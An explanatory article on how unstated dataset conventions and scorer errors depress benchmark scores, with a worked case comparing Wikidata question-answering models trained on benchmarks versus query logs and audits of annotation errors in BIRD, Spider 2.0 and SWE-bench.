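# When low benchmark scores reflect dataset conventions and not capability: how to tell, and what follows for claims of generalisation

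## What a benchmark score measures and what can lower it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence models, and companies and regulators treat the scores as measures of what a model can do. The score is usually a single number, such as the share of items the model got right. It depends partly on choices the benchmark's makers made when they recorded the correct answers, such as which of several acceptable database queries to store or where to draw the line between two labels. If the question does not state the choice, a model can solve the task and still be marked wrong, while a model trained on other items from the same benchmark could have learned the choice. Researchers need several checks to distinguish marks lost this way from a real lack of ability. The distinction matters most when someone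 uses the score to predict how a model will handle questions it has not seen before.

### A small invented benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts of the standard machine-learning benchmark: a problem that defines what the model has to predict, a dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models. Suppose somebody builds a benchmark on a database of an imaginary country's lakes. The benchmark has 1,000 English questions, each paired with a database query that answers it. A random 800 pairs form the training set, and the other 200 form the evaluation set.

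One test question is "What are the largest lakes in the country?" The stored query, or *reference answer*, sorts the lakes by surface area and keeps the first four. The question doesn't mention four, but the dataset's makers kept four rows whenever a question asked for "the largest" of something. A model reads the question and writes its own query. The *scorer*, the program or person that decides whether an output counts as correct, compares that query with the reference answer.

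The comparison can take several forms. *Exact match* compares the text of the two queries and gives 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The *F1 score* compares the rows that the two queries return. Precision (P) is the share of the model's rows that also appear in the reference result, recall (R) is the share of the reference rows that the model's query found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Here is what four different queries would get:

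| Model's query | Rows returned | Rows shared with reference | P | R | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By area, first 4, other variable names | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Every lake over 100 km² | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |
| By area, first 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0 |
| By depth, first 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Any of the first three queries in the table would satisfy a user, but the second returns one extra row and the third sets a different limit, so both score zero on exact match. F1 gives partial credit, but the query in the last row, which wrongly sorts by depth, still scores higher than the sensible top-ten list because it returns four rows and three of the deepest lakes happen to be large. A model that had learned the dataset makers' habit but not how to pick the right column would write this sort of query.

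The same problem occurs in real evaluations. In *GRASP*, Walter and Bast (2025) present a system in which a language model explores a knowledge graph (a database of facts stored as links between entities) and then writes a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for such databases. When they read through a sample of its results, they found some questions where the generated query and the reference were both reasonable but different, and others where the two differed only in the limit on the number of rows. They call the resulting F1 "unfairly low", but they do not count these cases, so the paper doesn't show how much they lower the score.

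### Conventions, and the two ways a scorer can err

The habit of keeping four rows is a *convention*, a choice the benchmark's makers made among several acceptable answers but did not state in the task. A *format mismatch* is a correct answer in a form that the scorer does not accept. For example, a model might write a correct query but put a sentence of explanation before it. If the *answer extractor*, the part of the scorer that finds the final answer in the model's text, passes all of that text to the database, the database returns a syntax error and the model gets zero.

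*Capability* here means what a model can do on the task, as a competent user would understand the task, once someone has told it what form the answer must take. A model that then ignores that form has failed at something a user may well care about, which isn't true of a model that had to guess the form and guessed wrong.

By that standard, a scorer can make a *false rejection*, counting a correct answer as wrong, or a *false acceptance*, counting a wrong answer as correct. If the four deepest lakes had also been the four largest, the depth query would have scored 1.00. Execution match has this known weakness because it compares only what two queries return when run.

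Both errors occur in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used for years in the main computer vision contest. Each picture has one label, and under the contest's usual metric a model gets five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a picture of a dog sitting on a street, labelled "miniature schnauzer". Five guesses that include the label and four absurd ones (tiger, pirate, shovel, fan) count as a success. Five plausible guesses that miss the label, such as "standard schnauzer", "mailbox" and "street sign", count as a failure. They cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, though the convention is to record only one.

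A little arithmetic shows what these errors do to a score. Let c be the share of questions that a model answers correctly by the competent user's standard, r the share of those correct answers that the scorer falsely rejects, and a the share of the wrong answers that it falsely accepts. With an all-or-nothing scorer,

score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a.

In an invented example, a model that has never seen the benchmark, with c = 0.80, r = 0.40 and a = 0.05, scores 0.49. A weaker model that has learned the conventions, with c = 0.60, r = 0.05 and a = 0.05, scores 0.59. With a equal, the weaker model scores higher whenever its advantage in r outweighs its disadvantage in c. Because the leaderboard reports one number and the equation has three unknowns, nobody can recover c from the score alone. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with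 Explanatory and Predictive Power* that an average score depends on both the benchmark and the system, and so does not estimate a capability.

### Which models have seen the conventions

The value of r differs between models mostly because of the examples each was given before the test. A *zero-shot* model gets the question and some general instructions, with no solved examples. A *few-shot* model gets a few solved examples in its prompt. A *fine-tuned* model has had further training on examples of the task, typically the benchmark's whole training set. In the invented benchmark, fine-tuning would include all 800 training pairs, so the model would very likely learn the four-row habit. A zero-shot model could have learned it only if its earlier training happened to include the benchmark.

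Walter and Bast sort existing question-answering systems along these lines and observe that the best published results usually come from fine-tuned systems, which can adapt to a benchmark's peculiarities and exploit similarities between its training and test sets. Few-shot prompting falls in between. When they gave GPT-4.1 mini three solved examples from the training set of WebQuestionsSP, a benchmark built on the knowledge graph Freebase, F1 rose from 46.1 to 57.4 with randomly chosen examples and to 71.0 with examples similar to the question. On QALD-10, a set of questions over Wikidata with queries written by experts, similar examples raised the score only from 66.7 to about 68. The 25-point gain on WebQuestionsSP should not be attributed entirely to conventions, because an example also shows how Freebase stores a given kind of fact, which is real knowledge of the database. Still, three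 examples are enough to convey some conventions, so a few-shot system should not be considered unexposed to a benchmark when its examples come from that benchmark.

Walter and Bast (2026) go further in a later paper, *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset*, and argue that three Wikidata benchmarks depend on query patterns that a model can learn only from those benchmarks' training sets.

### Three claims that one score has to carry

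The 200 test questions about lakes are an *in-distribution* test set, often called IID, for "independent and identically distributed", because they are drawn at random from the same source as the training questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for trusting a score on such a set: the test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be independent draws from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them. The average score on the test set then approximates the average the model would get on an endless supply of items from the same source.

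A large in-distribution test set measures agreement with its makers very precisely, but it does not reduce false rejections. With 200 all-or-nothing questions and a true success rate of 0.6, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. With 10,000 questions, it would be about half a point. False rejections would continue because the same makers would write the reference queries for the new questions and would go on keeping four rows.

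A high score supports the claim that the model matches this dataset, including its conventions. People often want to use the same score to support two further claims.

One is that *the model can do the task*. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this step conceptualisation. It requires that the benchmark capture the essentials of the task, that the data represent the task adequately, and that the metric reflect success at it. A convention breaks the last condition even if the questions are excellent. The zero-shot model's 0.49 understates what it can do, and the fine-tuned model's 0.59 is partly due to a habit that no user asked for.

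The other claim is that *the model generalises to new cases*, meaning questions from other sources, phrased by other people, with other reference answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this step extrapolation (their "generalisation inference" covers only new items from the same source, which often causes confusion). It needs evidence from other datasets, and how much evidence a single benchmark can give depends on the kind of test split. ImageNet again shows the difference between the claims. When researchers rebuilt its test set by imitating the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings better than claims about absolute error rates. This is good support for comparing models that have all trained on the same pictures. It is much weaker support for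 comparing a model that has trained on the benchmark with one that has not, because the conventions then affect the ranking too.

Authors often treat results on one dataset as evidence of a much broader ability. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point to claims of general reasoning ability that rest on graduate-level exam questions. A single task name may also cover quite varied tasks. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) found that models ranked at the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank near the bottom when the items asked them to complete a passage.

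### Construct validity

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they have to ask whether a test measures what people say it measures, a property they call *construct validity*. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the term to language models, defining it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. With 29 expert reviewers, they reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Exact matching was by far the most common metric, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks and exclusively by 40.7%. About a fifth (21.1%) asked for answers in a structured format such as JSON, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the papers that two of them read, so the percentages are best taken as approximate, but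 exact matching was clearly the most common metric. Bean and colleagues recommend testing format-following separately and letting a model retry, so that formatting errors are not mistaken for failure at the task.

Some direct evidence shows that the way a benchmark is scored affects its results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether two benchmarks rank models more alike when they share a concept or when they share a format for answering and scoring. Both predicted similar rankings, but shared format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for shared concept. They also compared their zero-shot rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large study that used few-shot prompts. The average rank correlation was 0.25 on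 the four benchmarks that combine free-form answers with exact match, and 0.74 on the ten others. They attribute the low correlation to formatting, which seems likely, although only three models appeared in both studies, so the correlations are very rough.

Since Noam Chomsky in the 1960s, cognitive scientists have drawn a related distinction between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does on an occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" but knows how to conjugate the verb. His contrasting example is a chimpanzee that researchers taught sign language, because chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English. It still failed to acquire the grammar, and the failure was more informative because that obstacle had been removed. Millière and Rathkopf (2024),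 in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that people who study language models use the distinction mostly to discount successes and seldom ask whether an incidental demand of the test caused a failure. Capability, as used here, is more modest than competence, because the model must still produce the answer and the only allowance is that it knows the required form.

### The order of the checks

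An evaluator who suspects that conventions have lowered a score can start with the existing outputs, reading a sample of the failures and sorting them by cause. The evaluator can then score the same outputs with a second answer extractor, and after that change the scorer to accept equivalent answers. If a gap remains, the models have to be run again with the convention stated in the prompt or shown in a few examples. The next steps are more demanding: giving every model the same training before comparing them, and choosing test splits that differ from the training data in a known way. People or language models can then judge whether the disputed answers are correct. If the score is still low after all these checks, the evaluator should accept it.

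## A worked case: two models that answer questions from Wikidata

Walter and Bast trained one question-answering system on three different collections of questions and queries to test the claim that some benchmarks depend on learned query patterns. On three benchmarks, the version trained on those benchmarks' own examples scored between 24 and 49 points higher than the version trained on other data. But a language model that compared the two versions' answers without seeing the references judged the lower-scoring version better on all three. Walter and Bast conclude that scores on these benchmarks mostly reflect knowledge of the benchmarks' own query patterns. Their results are fairly good evidence for this conclusion, but weaker evidence in defence of the lower-scoring version.

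### The system and its training data

Wikidata is the largest open general-purpose knowledge graph, with about 20 billion statements on more than 120 million items. A SPARQL query describes the facts to look for as short statements of subject, property and object, with a variable wherever something is unknown. The database returns every combination of values that makes all the statements true. For the question "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?", the query is:

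```
SELECT ?place WHERE {
  wd:Q104123 wdt:P57 ?d .
  ?d wdt:P19 ?place .
}
```

Here Q104123 is the film, P57 is "director" and P19 is "place of birth". The result is Knoxville.

The system in *GRISP* (Walter and Bast, 2026) builds such a query in two stages. A fairly small language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, first writes a skeleton, a query with plain words ("director", "place of birth") where the identifiers will go. The system then searches Wikidata for items and properties that fit each phrase, and the same model picks among the ten best candidates. If a choice fails, the system goes back and tries another. It stops at the first query that runs and returns at least one row, so syntax errors and empty answers should account for few of its failures.

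Most of the lost F1 comes from errors in the query skeleton. When Walter and Bast supplied the skeleton of the reference query, F1 rose from 46.5 to 94.6 on QALD-10, and from 84.4 to 98.6 on the development set of another benchmark, WikiWebQuestions. A dataset convention would also mostly affect the skeleton, since it fixes the number of conditions, the wording of each property and any limit on rows.

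The first version, called the *benchmark-trained* model here, learned from five existing Wikidata benchmarks. SimpleQuestions consists of questions that a single statement can answer. For LC-QuAD 2.0, crowd workers paraphrased questions produced from template-generated queries. WikiWebQuestions is a Wikidata version of WebQuestionsSP, whose questions come from Google's search suggestions. The other two are the expert-written QALD-10 and QALD-7, an earlier and smaller set from the same series. SimpleQuestions and LC-QuAD 2.0 supply more than nine tenths of the training examples, and the two QALD sets together supply only about 1%.

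The *log-trained* model learned from the new dataset, which is built from queries people sent to Wikidata's public query service in 2017 and 2018. Wikidata had anonymised these logs before release, removing comments, variable names and longer pieces of text, and many of the queries no longer returned anything. A language-model agent repaired the queries and wrote one to three English questions for each. After Walter and Bast removed the queries that still failed, 200,186 pairs remained. For this experiment they kept one query from each cluster of near-duplicates, which halved the dataset.

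Walter and Bast trained the *combined* model on both collections. They varied the number of passes through the data (7.4 for the benchmark-trained model, 4 for the log-trained one and 2.6 for the combined one) so that all three were trained on about the same number of examples.

### The scores

The scorer in Walter and Bast's software computes F1 from the returned rows and ignores extra columns, such as a name next to an identifier. These are the average F1 scores and the number of distinct query patterns in each dataset. A pattern is a query with its variables, items, properties and literal values replaced by blanks.

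| Test set | Distinct patterns | Benchmark-trained | Log-trained | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 2 in 27,924 queries | 90.5 | 41.4 | 90.4 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 45 in 30,152 | 73.3 | 42.6 | 70.6 |
| WikiWebQuestions | 187 in 4,316 | 78.2 | 54.5 | 78.1 |
| QALD-7 | 68 in 150 | 61.6 | 70.1 | 63.4 |
| QALD-10 | 352 in 806 | 32.4 | 49.9 | 40.3 |
| QAWiki | 334 in 518 | 32.6 | 47.3 | 45.0 |
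| SPINACH | 293 in 293 | 4.1 | 29.4 | 32.5 |
| Query logs | 79,980 in 200,186 | 6.8 | 57.6 | 56.9 |

SPINACH has another 27 queries that do not parse. Volunteers maintain QAWiki, and SPINACH comes from a forum where Wikidata users ask for help with queries. Neither has a training set, so both are out-of-distribution for all three models.

The log-trained model does far worse on the first three test sets and better on all the others, with a large lead on SPINACH, which contains forum users' problems. This is odd if the scores measure skill at writing queries, because the first three sets are the easy ones. A SimpleQuestions question needs a single fact, and its query has one statement. The average SPINACH query has 4.6 statements, and 89% of SPINACH queries use advanced features of the language.

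The log-trained model also scores higher on QALD-7 and QALD-10, although only the benchmark-trained model had trained on examples from the same source. This result is less impressive because those examples were such a small part of the benchmark-trained model's training. But the amount of log data does not explain the result, since a model trained on only 10,000 log pairs already beat the benchmark-trained model on QALD-7, QALD-10, QAWiki and SPINACH.

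Training on both collections narrows the gap to 0.1 points on SimpleQuestions and WikiWebQuestions and 2.7 on LC-QuAD 2.0. So the model trained only on logs scored lower because it lacked something in the benchmarks' training sets, not because log data prevents a model from doing well on them.

The combined model does worse on QALD-10, however, where its score drops from 49.9 to 40.3. It may have had too few passes over the log data, or it may have applied the simple patterns to questions that needed something else; the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Its three-point gain on SPINACH is probably noise, because scores on that test set varied by as much among models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 log pairs, with no clear trend.

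### Why a model can learn these conventions

SimpleQuestions has only two patterns, presumably because the unknown in a single statement can be either the subject or the object. Each pattern occurs about 14,000 times on average, compared with about 670 times in LC-QuAD 2.0, 23 in WikiWebQuestions, about two in QALD-10 and one in SPINACH. When the training and test questions come from the same source and share so few patterns, a model will have practised nearly every pattern in the test many times, along with whatever habits the dataset's makers had.

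At least one convention in LC-QuAD 2.0 is easy to see. Some of its stored queries check a year by searching for the digits as text within it, where most programmers would compare two numbers. According to the University of Freiburg's *GRISP material*, the researchers rewrote these queries to run on the university's database engine. This convention usually doesn't lower a model's F1 score, because both ways of checking the year return the same rows. A convention lowers the score only if it changes the rows, as the choice of a limit or a property can.

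In SimpleQuestions, the choice of item and property can become a convention. The original version, built on Freebase, includes the question "who wrote gulliver's travels?" It is unclear whether this refers to the film or the novel, but the scorer required one particular item and one particular property, such as the property for the writer of a film's story. *SimpleQuestions Nearly Solved* (2018) estimated that such ambiguities capped accuracy at 83.4%. That estimate doesn't apply to the Wikidata version, which contains fewer questions, and the F1 scorer used here would accept either reading if both led to Jonathan Swift. Where the readings lead to different people, a model has to guess which one the dataset's makers intended, and thousands of training examples make the guess easier.

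The pattern counts show only that a convention would be easy to learn if there were one. From twenty thousand examples of two patterns, a model also learns which Wikidata property goes with "plays for" or "is from", and a competent user would need to know that too. Walter and Bast also cite an earlier result on LC-QuAD 2.0, where a model given the correct items and properties generated the queries with an F1 of 92%. This shows that the remaining work is easy to learn from similar examples, but not whether that work is arbitrary or sensible.

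The log data also has conventions. About 27% of its queries limit the number of rows or skip some, compared with 3.5% in WikiWebQuestions and none in SimpleQuestions, and about 62% contain a filter. The repairing agent was also told to add the names of items where appropriate, and the questions in the largest cluster of near-duplicates all have the form "What is the name and description of the place with VICNAMES ID ...?" (VICNAMES is an Australian register of place names). A model trained on such pairs may well add a filter or a limit to a question that needs neither. Its low score on SimpleQuestions would then come from a clash between two sets of conventions, although some additions, such as a limit that cuts off correct answers, would be mistakes under either set. The benchmark-trained model's 6.8 on the log test set may partly reflect the same clash in reverse.

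### A comparison without the references

Walter and Bast suspected that the log-trained model's queries on the first three sets were sensible despite their low F1. To check, they had GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, choose the better of the two models' outputs for each question or declare a tie. They did not show it the reference.

| Test set | Prefers log-trained | Tie | Prefers benchmark-trained |
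|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 46.9% | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 36.1% | 33.0% | 30.9% |
| WikiWebQuestions | 51.1% | 15.8% | 33.1% |
| QALD-7 | 62.0% | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| QALD-10 | 55.6% | 28.7% | 15.7% |
| QAWiki | 59.8% | 23.4% | 16.8% |
| SPINACH | 72.1% | 24.8% | 3.0% |
| Query logs | 87.7% | 8.1% | 4.2% |

The judge preferred the log-trained model on every benchmark, although on LC-QuAD 2.0 the margin was small and a third of the comparisons were ties. On SimpleQuestions, the log-trained model was 49 points behind on F1 but 19 points ahead in the judge's comparisons.

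It is possible to work out how often the judge must have gone against the reference. On SimpleQuestions an answer nearly always gets full marks or none. When Walter and Bast trained the system on SimpleQuestions alone, it returned exactly the reference rows on 90.6% of the questions and had an F1 of 90.8. (They call this exact match, but in the terms used above it is execution match.) It is reasonable to assume, then, that the benchmark-trained model, with its F1 of 90.5, matches the reference on about 90% of the questions. The judge preferred the other model on 46.9%. Suppose that these include every question on which the benchmark-trained model missed. That accounts for only 10 points, and the rest must be questions on which it matched:

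0.469 + 0.90 − 1 ≈ 0.37.

So on at least 37% of the questions, the judge preferred a rival answer to one that matched the reference. This assumes that the F1 scores and the judge's percentages cover the same questions, or fair samples of them. The same reasoning gives about 27% on WikiWebQuestions and about 8% on LC-QuAD 2.0, if the share of full matches there is a point or two below the F1.

The judge may have overruled the reference on fewer than 37% of the questions, because the log-trained model's answer may also have matched the reference when the judge preferred it. That model's F1 of 41.4 means that it could match on up to 41% of the questions. All 37 points could fall among those, with both models returning the right rows and the judge choosing between them on some other ground. The judge's preferences would then not support Walter and Bast's explanation of the low F1. But the benchmark-trained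 model alone matched the reference on at least 49% of the questions (90 minus 41). At the other extreme, nearly all the judge's preferences for the log-trained model could fall there, which would strongly support the explanation. The percentages in the table are consistent with both extremes and anything in between.

### What the judge may have been responding to

If both answers were often right, the judge's choices probably depended on presentation. The log-trained model had learned from queries with readable variable names and, often, item names next to the identifiers. The scorer gives no credit for these features, but a judge or user might. This could explain why the judge preferred the log-trained model on every test set, but the model could also simply be better on most of them.

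A second comparison is also suggestive. Walter and Bast had the judge compare two log-trained models on QAWiki, one trained on 80,000 pairs and the other on 40,000. It called a tie on 59.4% of the questions, against 23.4% when it compared the log-trained model with the benchmark-trained one on the same test set. Models trained on data from the same source will write in a similar style, but they will also give more of the same answers, and either could explain the additional ties. The judge preferred the model trained on 80,000 pairs by 23.6% to 17.0%, even though its F1 was a point lower. Walter and Bast take this as another sign that F1 can miss an improvement, but with 518 questions, a one-point difference in F1 is too small to mean much in either direction.

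Poor reference answers are another possible cause, and there is independent evidence of them for at least one of the benchmarks. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports a manual review of more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets. Only 52% of the 100 pairs sampled from WebQuestionsSP were judged correct; the rest had inaccurate answers or badly posed questions. WikiWebQuestions uses the same questions with new queries, so it will have inherited the bad questions but not necessarily the bad answers. If the 52% figure held there too, a model that matched about three quarters of the references would have to match flawed ones on roughly a quarter of the questions. On those questions, a judge would have good reason to prefer a different answer.

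The judge could also have been lenient. Models that judge without a reference may accept a fluent query that uses the wrong property. The log-trained model may have benefited especially from this if its longer queries looked more careful.

### How far the authors' conclusion holds

Walter and Bast conclude from the scores and the preferences that SimpleQuestions, LC-QuAD 2.0 and WikiWebQuestions should not be used to test how well a question-answering system generalises. This advice would hold even if the judge was wrong every time, because a random test split over two patterns, or 45, can't show whether a model can handle a pattern it hasn't met. The benchmark-trained model's 4.1 on SPINACH suggests that it often can't. Its 90.5 on SimpleQuestions was therefore a very poor guide to its general skill with Wikidata.

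They also say the log-trained model scores low because the three benchmarks require patterns that a model can learn only from their training sets. This is harder to accept as it stands, because systems without that training score considerably higher than 41. Walter and Bast's earlier system GRASP, using the much larger model GPT-4.1, scored 67.6 zero-shot on SimpleQuestions and 62.1 on LC-QuAD 2.0. On WikiWebQuestions it scored about 75, only three points below the benchmark-trained model.

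The first two figures come from only 50 questions each, so they could be off by about 13 points, and GPT-4.1's original training data may have included some of the benchmark questions. Even so, they suggest that much of the log-trained model's shortfall could be made up without the training sets. Some of the shortfall was probably due to ordinary skill that a 7-billion-parameter model lacks, and some may be due to habits learned from the logs. The remaining gap on SimpleQuestions, from about 68 to 90, is more likely to reflect conventions, although real knowledge of Wikidata's properties would explain some of it too.

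Existing data could settle the question. Walter and Bast have released the three models' outputs, with an application for browsing them, through the University of Freiburg's *Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* page. On about half of SimpleQuestions, the benchmark-trained model matched the reference and the log-trained model did not. A person could read a hundred of these questions, with both queries and their results side by side, and count how many of the rejected answers a competent user would have accepted.

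## Reading the failures and sorting them by cause

Reading a sample of stored answers requires no new model runs and is usually the quickest way to find out whether conventions contributed to a low score. Several teams have audited well-known benchmarks and found flaws in a quarter to two thirds of the items they examined. Those rates don't translate directly into corrected scores, because a flawed item doesn't always lower a model's score and some audits looked only at items that models had failed.

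### Drawing the sample

Suppose a model passed 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. The evaluator randomly draws 100 of the 400 failures and 100 of the 600 passes, including passes because false acceptances (wrong answers scored as correct) occur only among them. To compare models, the evaluator draws separate samples for each one, because the share of correct answers that the scorer rejects can differ a lot between models.

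Someone who will not do the sorting then removes the model names, shuffles the 200 answers and hides which ones passed, because readers who know that an answer failed tend to look for something wrong with it. Two people who know the subject separately decide, from the question alone, whether a competent user would accept each answer. Only then do they look at the reference and the scorer's output and record a cause.

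They should report how often they agreed before they discussed anything. Raw agreement can be flattering, because two people who both call most answers wrong will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ is the share to expect by chance. If both people call 70% of the answers wrong, chance alone gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% agreement, so an observed 88% gives a kappa of 0.30/0.42, or about 0.71.

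Kappa also depends on how hard the cases are. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models judge whether the tests in coding benchmarks go beyond what the task states. Kappa was 0.82 on tasks that were clearly flawed or clearly fine on earlier evidence, and 0.61 on a whole benchmark. In a side experiment, showing the judges the reference solution raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.87 without measurably improving their accuracy. The reference may have swayed both judges in the same direction, which is a good reason to withhold it at first.

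### Six causes

| Cause | What the readers find | Example from the lake benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Answer not found | The output contains a correct answer, but the answer extractor missed it | A sentence of explanation comes before a correct query |
| Equivalent answer | The answer means the same as the reference but has another form | The same query with other variable names |
| Unstated convention | The answer differs on a choice that the task leaves open, and a user would be happy with either | The ten largest lakes, where the reference has four |
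| Ambiguous question | The question has two meanings that need different answers, and the model chose the other one | "Lakes in the north" could mean the northern province or the northern half of the country |
| Wrong reference | The stored answer is wrong and the model's answer is right | The stored query counts reservoirs, which the question excludes |
| Real error | The answer is wrong on any reasonable reading | The query sorts by depth |

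The readers assign a cause to each answer rather than to the item. If both the reference and the model's answer are wrong, they record a real error and note the faulty reference separately.

The difference between a convention and an ambiguity is small and depends on whether the user would accept either answer. In text classification, for example, the choice between two neighbouring labels for a borderline text is a convention if the user would accept either. When a question is ambiguous, the user had one meaning in mind, and an answer based on another meaning doesn't help. Both count as false rejections here because the model wasn't given the information it needed to choose the expected answer, but some evaluators will want to count ambiguous questions separately.

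For tasks with many possible solutions, Aggarwal and Hu ask whether the tests would accept every correct solution that competent developers might reasonably write if they had read the task but seen neither the tests nor the original solution. If the readers can describe such a solution that would fail, the tests contain an unstated requirement.

With passed answers, a reader may make the opposite mistake and fault an answer for omitting something that nobody asked for. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks with extra tests, classes a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt does not state it and most of the models that passed the task skip it. By that rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had underspecified prompts. The rule is easy to apply, but it would excuse a mistake that most models share, because it takes what most passing models do as the standard.

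### Errors in two text-to-SQL benchmarks

Text-to-SQL benchmarks test whether a model can turn an English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases made of tables. BIRD, one of the most widely used, provides background knowledge with many of its questions and scores answers by execution match. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset with 498 distinct questions, and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that had public reference queries. They found errors in 263 of the BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider questions (62.8%).

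The team first used an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, which checked each reference by running its own queries on the database. Two members then separately reviewed every item the agent flagged as incorrect or ambiguous, and all four discussed the disagreements. They also looked for the same mistakes elsewhere in each database and added errors that the company Arcwise had reported earlier. On Mini-Dev, the agent flagged 274 items and the team confirmed 228. The agent missed 23 of the 161 errors Arcwise had reported, so the manual search for repeated mistakes must have added about 12.

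One BIRD question is about which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The reference query sorts the schools by a column called "Enrollment (K-12)". The agent objected that K-12 includes kindergarten, and the reviewers looked the term up and agreed. But the background note given to the model with this question defines grades 1 through 12 as K-12. A system that followed the note would match the reference and be marked correct, while one that excluded kindergarten could be marked wrong. The 52.8% is therefore the share of items that are flawed, not the share of answers that were wrongly rejected.

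The most common kind of error in BIRD came from a poor understanding of the database and affected 152 of the 263 flawed questions. Ambiguous questions and unclear output formats, the group most likely to contain unstated conventions, affected 78 questions, or about 16% of Mini-Dev. The share of flawed questions therefore doesn't measure how common unstated conventions are. The clearest example of such a convention is in Spider 2.0-Snow, where a system must strip quotation marks from its output on seven questions, although their wording doesn't include this requirement.

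To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's full development set, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 systems on both versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and some systems moved nine places in the ranking. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. On average, 16.4 answers per system went from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, so correcting nearly half the questions raised the average score by only about 8 points.

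Some of these changes reflect a different task rather than regraded answers, because the team also reworded 19 questions and fixed 17 background notes. The 12 questions where only the reference query changed and CHESS went from wrong to right are cleaner evidence. In 11 of them, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected reference. In five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten the keyword DISTINCT, which stops a query from counting the same thing twice.

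SFT CodeS-15B, the system that lost the most, had omitted DISTINCT on two of the same questions and received credit for it. "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, so the system may have learned to omit it from BIRD's training examples, though two questions are too few to rule out an ordinary mistake.

The ranking changes are partly noise, since 100 questions is a small sample for ranking 16 systems. Still, the ranking on the original 100 questions agreed well with the ranking on the full development set (rank correlation 0.85) and poorly with the ranking after correction (0.32).

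### How the error rate depends on the auditors

Reported error rates vary considerably. Jin, Choi and colleagues give 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow in a companion paper, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections to 412 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set (27%), but it used a looser criterion, keeping any reference query that returned the same rows as a better one.

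*SALUS* (2026) describes a hand-checked set of 298 BIRD questions, of which 166 (56%) have errors. The set combines a random sample of 200 questions with 109 that the team already knew had errors. Since the set has only 298 questions, 98 of the known errors must lie outside the random sample, which leaves 68 errors among the 200, or 34%. Using 56% as BIRD's error rate would therefore overestimate it by more than half.

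Two teams can disagree about whether an item is an error or a convention. One question in the *SALUS* set asks for the account numbers of certain clients, and several accounts fit, but the reference query keeps only one. *SALUS* counts this as a wrong reference. BIRD's paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, reports that BIRD's makers had ruled in July 2023 that queries with and without tied results are both valid.

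BIRD's makers have also corrected the data more than once. After they cleaned the development set in September 2023, ChatGPT's score rose from 37.2% to 42.2% and GPT-4's from 46.4% to 49.2%. On November 6, 2025, they released another version after reviewing every question, and they thanked Arcwise and several GitHub users for reporting problems (BIRD, 2025). They maintain that some ambiguity is inherent in natural language, and they plan to let models ask for clarification. Spider 2.0's makers updated their reference queries on October 29, 2025. Jin and Zhu audited earlier versions of both benchmarks, so their rates do not describe the current versions.

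### Tests that reject working code

In SWE-bench, a model receives a code repository and the text of a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or feature request. It writes a patch, and the scorer runs tests that the model never sees. Developers wrote those tests to check one particular solution, the change that originally fixed the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a task where the patch had to reproduce the exact wording of a warning, which the developers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see. In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that software developers had screened for such problems.

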